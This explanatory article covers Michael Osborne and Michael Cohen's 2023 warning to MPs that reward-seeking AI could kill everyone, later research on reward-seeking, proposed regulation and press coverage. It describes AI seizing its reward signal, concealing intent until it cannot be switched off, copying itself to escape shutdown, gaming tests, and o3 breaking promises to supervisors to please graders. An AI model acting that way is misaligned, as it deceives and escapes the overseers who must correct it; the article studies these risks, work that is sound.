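# Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen's warning to MPs about AI extinction risk, January 2023

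## The hearing, the witnesses and what they said about the AI of 2023

On 25 January 2023 two machine learning researchers from the University of Oxford, Professor Michael Osborne and the doctoral student Michael Cohen, appeared before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee to discuss how the United Kingdom should govern artificial intelligence. Cohen told the MPs that superhuman AI, by which he meant AI that does almost any task better than people can, could kill everyone. Osborne backed him. Both thought regulation could prevent this, and Cohen wanted it to target one class of algorithms and leave most of AI alone. Within five months the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced a global summit on AI safety, but it is hard to tell how much the hearing contributed because so much else happened in AI that spring.

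### The committee and its inquiry

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that questions witnesses and reports on government policy. It cannot make law or bind ministers. The science committee mainly oversees one department, but it is also responsible for pressing the whole government to base its decisions on sound scientific evidence. People submit written evidence on paper and give oral evidence in a recorded session. Q28 in the transcript means question 28.

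The MPs opened their inquiry into AI on 20 October 2022, the month before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, when most of the public had little reason to think about the subject. They wanted to know how AI was affecting society and the economy, whether and how the state should regulate it, and what to make of the government's own proposals. These aims appear in the inquiry's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), published after the committee had been renamed the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

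Computer Weekly, a technology trade magazine, reported that the MPs set out to scrutinise the government's "pro-innovation framework", a plan from July 2022. Osborne told the hearing that the plan identified two characteristics of AI, adaptiveness and autonomy, and left what counts as AI to be judged case by case. A white paper followed in March 2023, with five broad principles for existing regulators to apply in their own sectors and no new AI law at first. In January, the government had a draft approach and no legislation, so it was a fairly good time for a witness to seek changes.

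### The two witnesses

Osborne was professor of machine learning at Oxford and co-founder of Mind Foundry, an AI company. Osborne is listed as Michael in the parliamentary record but as Maike in *Professor Maike Osborne speaks on the governance of AI at Commons Committee* (Mumby, 2023), a news item for Exeter, Osborne's Oxford college. Osborne's technical work is in Bayesian optimisation and probabilistic numerics, statistical methods that help automate the building of machine learning systems. Outside the field, Osborne was better known for forecasts about automation and jobs, and co-directed an Oxford programme on technology and employment. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, Osborne argued for stricter regulation of private AI firms and a bigger role for public research institutions.

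Cohen was Osborne's student. He was working on a doctorate at Oxford and planned to move to Berkeley to work with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist prominent in the debate about AI risk, according to the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He studied how very capable artificial agents would behave and how to design safe ones. In *Michael Cohen*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, he wrote that advanced agents planning over the long term would probably tamper with the systems that give them feedback on their performance, and that this would probably end biological life. So his claim to MPs came from his own research and was not a reaction to ChatGPT. The committee also heard one line of work from a supervisor and his student, not two independent opinions.

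Osborne and Cohen also made their case in two joint written submissions, which the committee lists as GAI0046 and GAI0116 among more than a hundred from companies, charities and academics. The second number comes near the end of the series, so that submission probably arrived later. At the hearing, two Conservative MPs drew on the witnesses' written evidence. Greg Clark, the chair, mentioned a passage on the economic value of different types of AI. Aaron Bell turned to what he called the "slightly bleaker part" and picked out the words "catastrophic" and "existential risk". Existential risk covers human extinction and also permanent ruin short of it. The MPs therefore had notice of the warning.

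### From definitions to Q28

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had set aside an hour for Osborne and Cohen, starting at 9.30 am, according to its meeting notice, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Cohen attended in person. Osborne joined by video from the Far East; his picture froze during a question about parole, and he later disappeared from view when the lights went out. The official transcript, the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), contains 54 questions for the two of them, and most of the first half dealt with topics that any hearing on AI might have covered that winter.

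Clark began by saying that he had asked ChatGPT for three questions a select committee might ask about regulating AI, and that within two seconds it had produced three very like the committee's own. He first asked Osborne how to define AI. Osborne was content with the government's definition but worried that a firm might evade it by having a "human dummy" rubber-stamp a machine's decisions, then arguing that the rules on AI did not apply. He said that no definition would ever fit everything, so regulators should look at each application on its merits.

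Cohen later took a different view. He called AI "the wrong concept" for a regulator and wanted rules that name a particular kind of algorithm, regardless of its use. Osborne then endorsed everything Cohen had said. The two positions are compatible, since a country could regulate uses in general and also ban a few designs, but nobody on the committee asked the witnesses how to reconcile them.

Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, next asked where bias comes from. Osborne said one cause was bad data. Amazon had to admit in 2018 that a hiring algorithm favoured men over women whose CVs were otherwise identical. The other cause was that a machine pursues the goal people state, which may differ from the one they intend. He illustrated this with a story from Paris in 1908 about a dog that was given a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and then started pushing children in. Cohen added that bias also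 arises when a model is too simple to represent what is going on and relies on the first pattern it finds. If few chief executives are women, it will infer that women don't do that sort of work.

Butler then raised the case of a Black man in America who had spent a week in jail, accused of a robbery in a place he had never visited. Osborne said he would not use AI for that kind of policing. Mind Foundry was working with the police in Scotland, but on paperwork, processing case reports and picking out names and other details so that officers could link large databases. Osborne later said that Parliament should outlaw police use of facial recognition. When Graham Stringer, also Labour, asked why, Osborne said "perhaps I have gone too far" and that a ban deserved consideration.

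Clark suggested that software would soon diagnose patients better than the most eminent physician. Osborne advised against using AI for diagnosis straight away. He recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had forecast in 2016 that radiologists would be out of work within six years, yet they were still working in 2023. Osborne saw more value in using AI to handle letters and data in the health service, which until very recently had been the world's largest buyer of fax machines.

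Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative who co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI, asked for one example of AI replacing people in their jobs instead of helping them. Cohen had none, and offered a comparison with what happened to horses after the combustion engine. He said examples were lacking because AI could not yet do what people do, and he did not expect it to encroach gradually on human work. Osborne gave the example of fashion models. In 2013 his team had estimated a 98 per cent chance that models' work could be automated, and people had laughed, but by 2023 firms were selling computer-generated models to fashion brands.

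Cohen had tried to raise his own subject early on. At Q15 he said that good machine imitations of people might make the economy grow "unfathomably", but that this possibility was very close to a problem, which he offered to discuss. Clark told him they would get to it in due course. They did so 13 questions later, exactly halfway through the panel's questions, when the Conservative MP Tracey Crouch asked about the risks that AI poses to its users and to people who meet it in everyday life. Cohen replied that superhuman AI carried a different class of risk, "which is that it could kill everyone".

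The MPs discussed extinction only briefly at a time. Metcalfe asked whether one could just pull the plug, heard why that might fail, called the scenario unrealistic and returned to whether AI systems give repeatable results. Bell raised extinction again at Q41, comparing it with the old fear that the particle accelerator at CERN would end the universe, and his question led to the longest discussion of the subject. The discussion then moved to self-driving cars and the prisoner's dilemma. The day's second panel covered cancer scans, fraud detection and business uses of AI.

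Mumby's account of the session, written a week later, covered bias, routine work, the dog in the Seine and the danger of an AI arms race, but did not mention extinction. She also credited Osborne with the image of a dog that finds the treat cupboard and helps itself, but it was Cohen who used it, in his answer at Q28.

### Osborne on the limits of ChatGPT

Neither witness was impressed by the AI that existed. Stringer asked whether recent progress had made obsolete the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person cannot tell it from a human. Cohen thought it was still a decent test. Osborne added that the programs that had passed it tended to imitate children or people writing in a second language, and that AI was "very far from human-level intelligence". Osborne gave the example of ChatGPT failing to work out how to join two pieces of paper with only a pair of scissors and a sticking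 plaster, although almost any child would see that the plaster sticks. Osborne said the text the model learned from had no examples of a plaster being used that way, so the model did not understand that it was possible.

Those remarks describe the ChatGPT of January 2023. Neither fairly describes the leading models of late 2026, and the plaster puzzle soon became outdated. Osborne had allowed for such progress. He said in the same session that language models had quickly and massively improved on what people thought possible, and that AI far more capable than any human might well arrive this century, though not immediately. Cohen put a small chance on seeing it within five years and said it might take 60. The case for taking extinction seriously never depended on how clever ChatGPT was, so the plaster puzzle did not count against it in 2023, and a model solving the puzzle now does not prove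 it.

Osborne expected machines to take over routine, repetitive tasks with low-level decisions very quickly, but not tasks that need a deep understanding of people, such as leadership, mentoring, negotiation and persuasion, which Osborne pointed out were what MPs do all day. Osborne was confident of this for "at least the next five years", and much less sure beyond that. Five years from the hearing is January 2028, so the forecast has a little over a year left to run. Even then it will be hard to score, because Osborne said that AI was unlikely to be "a competitor to humans" in such work, and an AI could win a persuasion experiment long before it replaced any negotiators. Osborne called prediction "a mug's game" and noted that experts had expected driverless cars too soon and language models too late.

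### What Parliament had heard before

"Existential risk" and "AI" had been mentioned together in Parliament before this hearing. Two years earlier, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber, was examining how the government prepares for disasters and invited Simon Beard of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to give evidence (House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). Beard joked about sounding like a doom-monger, then spent much of the time urging peers to look beyond computers to food supply and climate change. On AI, Beard talked about hackers using it to deceive people and about how unsettled the science was. The closest anyone came to discussing extinction was when John Thornhill of the Financial Times said that experts disagreed about the existential risks of AI, with Stuart Russell at one end of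 the spectrum and the roboticist Rodney Brooks at the other, though he did not explain what either man believed.

The Cambridge centre went further in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, in which Avin, Sundaram and colleagues gave the Lords committee a definition of existential risk that begins with the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth. They named AI and biotechnology as technological drivers of extreme risks, and called for urgent work on governing AI while countries were still setting the norms. They also recommended that the UK pursue arms control for military AI, especially where it involves nuclear weapons. They did not describe how an AI system might itself cause human extinction.

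One of their co-authors, Jess Whittlestone, returned for the Commons inquiry. By then she was head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, and she co-wrote a submission recommending that the UK become a leader in managing extreme risks from AI, according to CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*. The MPs later cited three dangers from it: new biological or chemical weapons, accidental escalation between states and a weaker nuclear deterrent. In most of these, people or governments do the harm and AI makes it easier. Osborne and Cohen instead warned that an AI might kill everyone while doing what its training had taught it to do. They gave this warning in oral evidence, where MPs could challenge it.

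## Why they said AI could kill everyone, and what they wanted regulated

Cohen's argument starts from reinforcement learning, a way of training AI in which a system tries actions, receives a score called the reward, and gradually learns to choose actions that score higher. Engineers have used this method to build programs that beat people at chess and Go. Cohen told the MPs that it was broadly similar to training an animal with treats, and at Q28 he used two animal examples to explain how it could go wrong.

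Cohen first gave the example of a dog that gets a treat for sitting. It will learn to sit, and will keep doing so as long as that is the only way to get the treat. If it finds the treat cupboard, it can help itself, which is consistent with its training because it learned to get treats and has found a quicker way. A dog that does this is a nuisance at worst, so Cohen then gave the example of a bear. Someone who walks into the woods with a bag of treats and hands them to a bear one by one for good behaviour will probably lose the bag, because the bear is strong enough to take it.

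Cohen thought the same change would happen in AI. While a system is too weak to interfere with its feedback, its best way to get a high reward is to do what people want. Once it is strong enough to interfere, the same algorithm would produce completely different behaviour, so a long record of obedience from weak systems is little evidence of how a strong one would behave.

People would die, Cohen said, because an AI that had seized control of its reward would direct as much energy as it could to keeping that control and leave none for them. It could still lose the reward if, for example, people fought back or a machine broke down. Each extra safeguard would make that a little less likely but use some energy, and a system that pursues only its reward would have no reason to stop adding safeguards. A University of Oxford news item on the research, *Future AI could present a serious danger to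 humans*, gives growing food as an example of what people would be unable to do without energy.

### The box and the camera

Cohen and Osborne had already published a technical version of this argument with Marcus Hutter, a theorist of ideal reasoning agents, in the 2022 AI Magazine paper *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Cohen and Hutter also explained it for general readers in an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. They wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

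The paper's main example is a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how well the world is going. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is whatever number the camera reads. The number on the box is always accurate, so the example sets aside the familiar problem of giving a machine a badly chosen goal.

The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. It might be the number on the box, or it might be the number that the camera sees. The two have always matched, so its experience fits both explanations equally well. But the agent can separate them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6:

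| | Box shows | Camera sees | Reward if the box matters | Reward if the camera matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the way | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper in the way | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

The camera supplies the reward, so the agent receives 1 and learns that its reward never depended on the box itself. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from taking the paper away.

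The agent doesn't need to strongly suspect this in advance. Suppose it gives the camera explanation a 1 per cent chance and expects another 1,000 readings. If that explanation is right, the paper adds 0.4 to each reading, or 400 in all, so the expected gain is 1 per cent of 400, which is 4. The test loses at most one reading, worth 0.6, so with these numbers a careful planner would run it.

The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at thinking up explanations, and that it sensibly weighs the benefits and downsides of an experiment. It also assumes that the agent has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended, and that the experiment has little downside. To get from the piece of paper to a catastrophe, the argument further assumes that an agent with enough ways to act could find some means of controlling its reward, and that it would beat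 the people who tried to stop it. The assumption about bias is the most useful one for engineers, because an agent that started out convinced that the box was what mattered might never pick up the paper.

### The MPs' objections

At Q35, Metcalfe suggested pulling the plug. Cohen agreed that this would work today, and said "we wouldn't even need to". But he said a system much smarter than people would presumably give no sign of trouble while they could still switch it off. If he were such an AI, he might start by getting onto the internet and copying his code to a machine that nobody knew about.

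Metcalfe thought this unrealistic and asked whether regulators could at least demand repeatable results. Cohen said that would help in some settings, but that running many tests on a system would not reveal whether it would do something catastrophic. This follows from the bear example, since any safe test happens while the system is too weak to take over. It also makes his claim hard to refute, because good behaviour in such tests never counts against it, so the case has to rest on analysis of the algorithms.

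When Bell drew a comparison with CERN at Q41, Cohen answered that both fears look reasonable at first glance, but that when academics looked more closely, the fear about the particle accelerator went away and the one about AI did not. He made this sound more settled than it was, because plenty of AI researchers had looked and were not worried. Physicists also knew that cosmic rays had struck the Earth at higher energies than CERN's for billions of years without destroying it, and Cohen had no comparable evidence about AI.

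Osborne came closest to offering such a natural experiment. He said AI was an attempt to bottle what had let humans change the face of the earth, and so it would pose as much risk to people as people had posed to the dodo. The dodo's extinction shows what can happen to a species when a more capable one arrives, but it isn't evidence about whether engineers can choose what an AI pursues. Cohen thought they could.

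Bell also asked whether the complexity of nature might limit AI. Cohen knew of no limit except the laws of physics, and noted that people had called heavier-than-air flight impossible "while birds were flying around them". Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP and a biologist, wondered whether regulation could keep an AI in check by making it value the electricity and maintenance it depends on. Cohen replied that a sufficiently advanced system would start to worry about electrical failures anyway, because they would interfere with its goals. He doubted that anyone could write a rule that made it feel "beholden to a higher master", as Fletcher put it. On his account, her idea might even backfire, since a system that knows it depends on electricity has a reason to take control of the supply.

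Cohen said at Q26 that he had "no idea" when superhuman AI would come. He thought this was a reason to prepare for it to come early, because anyone caught unprepared would be out of luck. At Q50 he recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Cohen was confident that AI was at least several years from what he described. But when Bell suggested that it might take people by surprise, he agreed that the world might look much the same only months before.

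### Do trained systems pursue reward?

The weakest step in the argument is Cohen's assumption that a system trained with reward will end up pursuing reward. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that such systems do not, in general, optimise for reward.

Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. If an engineer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the presses strengthen the robot's habits of spotting rubbish, picking it up and dropping it in the bin. The robot may later learn that the button shapes its behaviour, but it has no particular reason to grab the button. Turner also pointed out that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet most people don't organise their lives around that. Both points were put to Cohen in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

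Turner and Cohen were partly discussing different kinds of system. Turner was writing about training methods that adjust a neural network's tendencies without explicit planning. He accepted that AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a perfect planner, would seize its reward, but denied that real systems were becoming like AIXI. The agent with the camera is much closer to AIXI because it considers explanations of its reward and plans using the best one. How far the argument applies to real AI therefore depends on how much real AI comes to work like that agent.

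Language models have since made Turner less confident. He had reasoned that a system early in training would have no thoughts about reward, so training could not strengthen them. But a language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner later acknowledged that he had overlooked this. He defended the rest of his position in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He argued that when models cheat on coding tests, for example by writing the expected answers into the program, they have found an unintended way to pass, which doesn't show that they care about the score.

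In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) uses examples to distinguish reward-hacking from reward-seeking. A program that spins in circles to collect points in a boat-racing game is reward-hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of reward. A model that considers cheating on a test but holds back because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking. Its behaviour looks perfect, so observers who only count how often models cheat would miss it.

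Meinke belongs to a team from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research that found a way to measure reward-seeking directly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and compared what they did. They did not state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

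They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish the job without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that an early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion and 24 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 points. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, a gap of 78 points.

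The late version had been breaking its promise about as often before it read any of the documents. The belief that its grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, so its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

This is close to the example of the box. The grader and the developer normally want the same thing, just as the camera's reading normally matches the number on the box. The researchers used documents to make the grader's and developer's wishes conflict, much as the piece of paper makes the camera's reading differ from the box's number. The late version of o3 mostly did what it thought would please the grader, which is far short of taking control of the grader. Turner points out that when Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, Claude almost never did so in about 33,000 trials.

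The result also may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it during a training course on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers, though one attempt on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 finding. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

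Researchers have begun to work out when reward-seeking should emerge. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which links the spread of a trait to how closely it correlates with reproductive success, and replaces reproductive success with reward. In a toy system, a trait that had no effect on reward still spread if it tended to accompany actions that scored well, and declined if it accompanied actions that scored badly. A trait could not spread if none of the available actions displayed it. This supports Turner's point that reward-seeking can't grow from nothing, but a language model that has read about graders already has something for training to build on.

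*Physics of RL* uses another toy model to argue that variety in training matters. A habit of sorting rubbish scores well only on tasks that involve rubbish, while working out what the grader rewards scores well on almost any task. In this model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is diverse enough. If that's right, it's bad news, because AI companies are training their models on ever more kinds of task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common, which would let researchers test such arguments with numbers.

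Even a confirmed reward-seeker might not be the kind Cohen had in mind. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour, and not an especially likely one. The classic reward-seeker it describes cares about its score on the current training episode, so it has much less to gain from world domination than a system that plans to protect its reward for centuries. Evidence since 2023 has made the first half of Cohen's argument more plausible, but it hasn't yet shown a system planning to secure its reward over the long term, which is what he wanted the law to address.

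### Regulating the algorithm

When Crouch concluded from all this that nobody could reduce the risk, Cohen told her they could. "Thank goodness," she said. His remedy relied on a distinction between prediction and planning. A system that only predicts, such as one that forecasts the weather, isn't choosing actions to bring about a result, and he saw no reason to expect it to take over. The same went for a system that imitates people. It would not take over the world any more than the person it was copying would. (The transcript has Cohen talking about "training a human to imitate AI", but he clearly meant the reverse.)

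That left what Cohen called "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world". Such a system learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to choose actions for their long-term effects. Cohen thought regulators would find this class far easier to define than AI, and could ban the dangerous systems within it while preserving most of the economic value.

Crouch asked how anyone could regulate a black box, meaning a model whose inner workings people can't read. Cohen proposed regulating how models are trained. Engineers may not understand the network that training produces, but they know which training method they used and what goal they set. An inspector could check both without understanding the model's inner workings. When Crouch asked whether the regulator could itself be an AI, Cohen said it might help, "but I think humans could manage".

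Cohen developed the proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an April 2024 article in *Science*. His co-authors included Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. They argued that governments should ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and tightly control the resources needed to build them. They said safety tests could not solve the problem, for the reason Cohen had given Metcalfe: a capable agent might behave well because it had noticed the test, and a test realistic enough to fool it might be dangerous. Under their proposal, regulators would list dangerous capabilities and estimate the resources, such as computing power, needed to build an agent that had them. This turned the distinction between algorithms into something closer to a licensing rule, with a threshold that officials could measure.

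The main difficulty now is that the same model can fall on both sides of Cohen's line. A modern language model first learns to predict human text, which he would have left unregulated, and then goes through a great deal of reinforcement learning, as in the o3 run that Højmark and colleagues studied. Whether such a model counts as a long-term planning agent depends on how far ahead its training teaches it to plan, and companies want agents that can handle longer and longer jobs. In January 2023, few valuable products seemed to fall under the rule, so it seemed unlikely to cost companies much. Today it might cover some of the most valuable ones, or a regulator might have to set the threshold so high that it covered none of them.

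### Arms races and the button on Mars

At Q44, Bell raised the concern that a British ban would do little good if other countries went ahead, and that nobody would have to follow global rules even if they existed. Cohen replied that if there were a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that actually killed everyone when pressed, and every government understood this, there would be no space race to reach it.

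The argument is sound, but it works only if governments believe it. In an ordinary arms race each side fears that the other will win, whereas nobody wins by pressing this button. Governments could still disagree about the odds. Suppose a government counts dominance as a gain of 10 and extinction as a loss of 100. It would press the button if it put the chance of extinction below about 9 per cent. A government that put the chance at 5 per cent would therefore go to Mars, and one that put it at 20 per cent would try to stop the first. Cohen's condition of "a shared understanding of the risks" is by far the hardest part of the plan.

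Osborne thought the race had already begun, between the United States and China and among technology firms. In response to competition from OpenAI, Google had called back its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing AI tools. When Clark asked whether "arms race" was a metaphor, Osborne said it was quite literal, since AI can steer drones and interpret satellite images. Firms had a similar incentive to be first with an AI that could eliminate the competition, and the worry was that such an AI might go on to eliminate others too. Osborne wanted governments to act on the precautionary principle and gain as much time as they could.

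Osborne did see some reason for hope in nuclear weapons, which the world had been "pretty good" at regulating for several decades despite the advantage they offered. If countries came to see advanced AI as similarly dangerous, Osborne said, perhaps they could agree on similar rules. But Osborne was referring to success in preventing the use of nuclear weapons, which several countries still built. Cohen's proposal requires governments to prevent dangerous AI from being built.

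## How the press reported the warning

Newspapers began reporting the hearing within a day. Most led with Cohen's answer at Q28, that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". Few explained that he was worried about only one class of algorithm.

### How far the story travelled

The Telegraph's headline was "Advanced AI 'could kill everyone', warn Oxford researchers". Tangermann summarised the Telegraph's report for the American technology site Futurism in *Oxford Scientists Warn AI Could Be More Deadly Than Nuclear Weapons*. The Times had covered the hearing by 28 January, when McAdam (2023) wrote on a personal blog, in *The Times Issues Warning on AI*, that such warnings were normal in the tabloids but surprising in so staid a paper. The Daily Mail compared the predictions to the plot of The Matrix, a film in which machines rule people. The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction,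 MPs told* carried a photograph of a protest against "killer robots", weapons that choose their own targets, which are a different problem from the one Cohen described.

The story reached Turkey on 26 January with TRT World's *Researchers warn AI could one day 'kill everyone'* (2023), Sri Lanka on 29 January with the Sunday Observer's *AI could kill off the human race* (2023), and Jamaica on 2 February with the Jamaica Gleaner's *Robots could drive humanity to extinction* (2023). The Gleaner filed it under "Stranger Than Fiction" and called the witnesses "boffins". Gizmodo, another American technology site, later covered the hearing in a short list entry, *British doctoral student tells Parliament*, which ends with the comment "Fun."

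Much of the coverage was recycled. The Week's *Call for regulation to stop AI ‘eliminating the whole human race’* is a round-up of the Telegraph, The Times and the Mail. It quotes the Mail's sentence about The Matrix. The same sentence appears word for word in Sri Lanka's Sunday Observer, which had evidently reprinted at least part of the Mail's text. The Gleaner used copy credited to BANG Bizarre, and TRT World credited unnamed agencies. The number of articles is therefore a poor guide to how many journalists had followed the hearing.

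The coverage came before AI and extinction was a common subject. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, wrote that it had become a major talking point by the end of May. Roe and Perkins, in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, analysed 671 UK news headlines about AI from January to May 2023 and found the picture "complex and at times paradoxical". The headlines are not evidence of what readers came to believe.

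### Who said what

Nearly all the quotations in the general press came from the witnesses' answers to five of the 54 questions. Cohen said at Q28 that AI could kill everyone, and described the dog at the treat cupboard. He explained at Q35 why people might not be able to switch the AI off. Osborne called the bleak scenario realistic at Q45 and talked about arms races at Q46 and Q47.

The wording varies slightly. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2023) has "which is that it could kill everyone", while the Telegraph had "which is, well, it could kill everyone". Parliament's reporters usually tidy up spoken English, and the transcript gives its publication date as 26 January, the day after the hearing, so the first journalists were probably quoting what they had heard. Small differences like this don't count against them. The phrase "eliminating the whole human race", which several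 outlets put in quotation marks, is harder to judge. In the transcript, Osborne worries about AI that "perhaps eliminates all human life", which means the same thing.

The transcript is much better evidence of who was speaking, and several outlets got that wrong:

| Remark | Speaker in the transcript | Speaker in the press |
|---|---|---|
| AI could be as good at "outfoxing us geopolitically" as it is at games | Cohen, Q41 | Osborne, in The Independent |
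| There is no limit to how far AI could advance | Cohen, Q43 | Osborne, in TRT World |
| The "bleak scenario is realistic" | Osborne, Q45 | Cohen, in the Sunday Observer |
| The world is in a "massive AI arms race" | Osborne, Q46 | Cohen, in TRT World |
| Countries could perhaps regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons | Osborne, Q45 | Cohen, in Gizmodo |
| A dog that finds the treat cupboard will help itself | Cohen, Q28 | Osborne, in Mumby's college news item |

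The Sunday Observer and TRT World both presented Cohen's remark about limits and Osborne's remark about the bleak scenario as a single passage, and wrongly credited all of it to one witness. The Sunday Observer named Cohen, and TRT World named Osborne.

None of these swaps gave a witness an opinion he rejected, because Osborne had endorsed everything Cohen said. But a reader who saw both arguments under one name would have had trouble separating Osborne's comparison with the dodo from Cohen's reasoning about reward.

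### Changes of meaning

Osborne told MPs that if everyone came to see "advanced AI as being of comparable danger to nuclear weapons", countries could perhaps agree on similar rules. Tangermann kept the condition, but The Independent shortened the sentence to "AI is as comparable a danger as nuclear weapons", and The Week and Gizmodo printed the same awkward wording.

The cut distorts Osborne's view less than it seems to, since he plainly did think that advanced AI could be that dangerous. But he was talking about a future technology, and the fragment reads like a description of AI in general, at a time when many readers were trying ChatGPT for the first time. The cut also removed his reason for making the comparison, which was to give the MPs some hope. Tangermann's article quotes accurately, but it changes "comparable" to "at least as dangerous" in the text and then to "more deadly" in the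 headline.

According to The Week, the Telegraph reported that MPs "heard how advanced AI could take control of its own programming". Cohen had instead described an AI that takes control of its feedback while its programming stays the same. He told Crouch that gaining power "would actually be what its algorithm tells it to do". Rewriting its own programming makes a machine sound rebellious, which suited the comparisons with films. The Jamaica Gleaner described robots taking people by surprise "with their attack", as in The Terminator, and Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper, mentioned Skynet and HAL 9000 in *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI*. Neither witness mentioned a film, though Metcalfe referred to Cohen's "Terminator" plot.

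Futurism's subheading was "In the wrong hands, superhuman AI 'could kill everyone.'" That describes misuse, whereas Cohen warned of an AI that kills people because no one controls it. Tangermann also reported Cohen as arguing that people need to be able to shut down systems that become much smarter than them. Cohen had argued that by then it would probably be too late. According to the article, both witnesses predicted AI more capable than humans "as soon as the end of the century". Cohen had said there was a small chance of it within five years and that it might take 60, so even his later date was well before 2100.

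TRT World opened with a warning that people could do nothing to stop AI from killing everyone unless they regulated it like nuclear weapons. This presented regulation as a way to prevent that outcome, as Cohen had in his reply to Crouch at Q29. But TRT World also described Osborne as calling for rules on AI "when used for military purposes", which is much narrower than his proposal, because he also wanted to slow the race among technology firms.

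Other reports quoted Osborne roughly correctly but connected his remarks wrongly. The Week reported that he called the bleak scenario realistic because of the arms race. The reason he gave was that AI is an attempt to bottle what makes humans special, and the arms race came up in the next answer, to a different question. Cherwell put Osborne's remark about a "human dummy" who rubber-stamps an AI's decisions right after a sentence about drones that kill without human intervention. That remark came from the first answer of the day and was about firms dodging the rules on AI. Osborne had mentioned drones only to say that AI could control them more effectively.

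### What most reports left out

Two questions after Q28, Cohen said that the danger came only from "a specific subclass of algorithms". The coverage hardly mentions this qualification, although it was close to the quote "it could kill everyone". TRT World came nearest, reporting a call to stop "dangerous systems and risky algorithms", but did not explain which algorithms were risky. The Independent told readers that AI should be regulated like nuclear weapons. That would include weather forecasting and spam filters, which Cohen wanted to leave alone.

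The Independent and Futurism both quoted the dog at the treat cupboard but also left out the bear, which is where the threat comes from. Futurism went straight to the AI using up everyone's energy. The Independent instead used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that destroys humanity because someone told it to make as many paperclips as possible. That example is about a badly chosen goal, the problem Cohen and Osborne had set aside in their 2022 paper. TRT World did mention the paper, and quoted a tweet in which Cohen called an existential catastrophe "not just possible, but likely" under the conditions the paper had identified.

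The Times cited a survey by a New York University team, in which more than a third of 327 AI scientists agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The Week added Time magazine's observation that the other 64 per cent did not agree. Respondents could agree without thinking such a catastrophe likely, and a nuclear war need not kill everyone. The survey therefore shows that serious worry was fairly common in the field, but not that the scientists accepted Cohen's argument.

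In the trade press, Computer Weekly's *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom* led on technology firms cutting corners to keep up with each other, then turned to jobs, and never mentioned the warning that AI might kill everyone. It quoted Osborne on the advantages of being first to develop "a really sophisticated AI", but left out the end of the same answer, where he worried that such an AI might not stop at eliminating the competition. It also reported Osborne's view that any definition of AI must be flexible, but not Cohen's view that AI was the wrong thing to define. Mumby's account for Exeter College concentrated on jobs and bias, and it too named the arms race, as perhaps the most immediate risk. Both articles reflect how the MPs spent most of the hour better than the Telegraph's headline does, but readers of either would have missed the witnesses' most serious warning.

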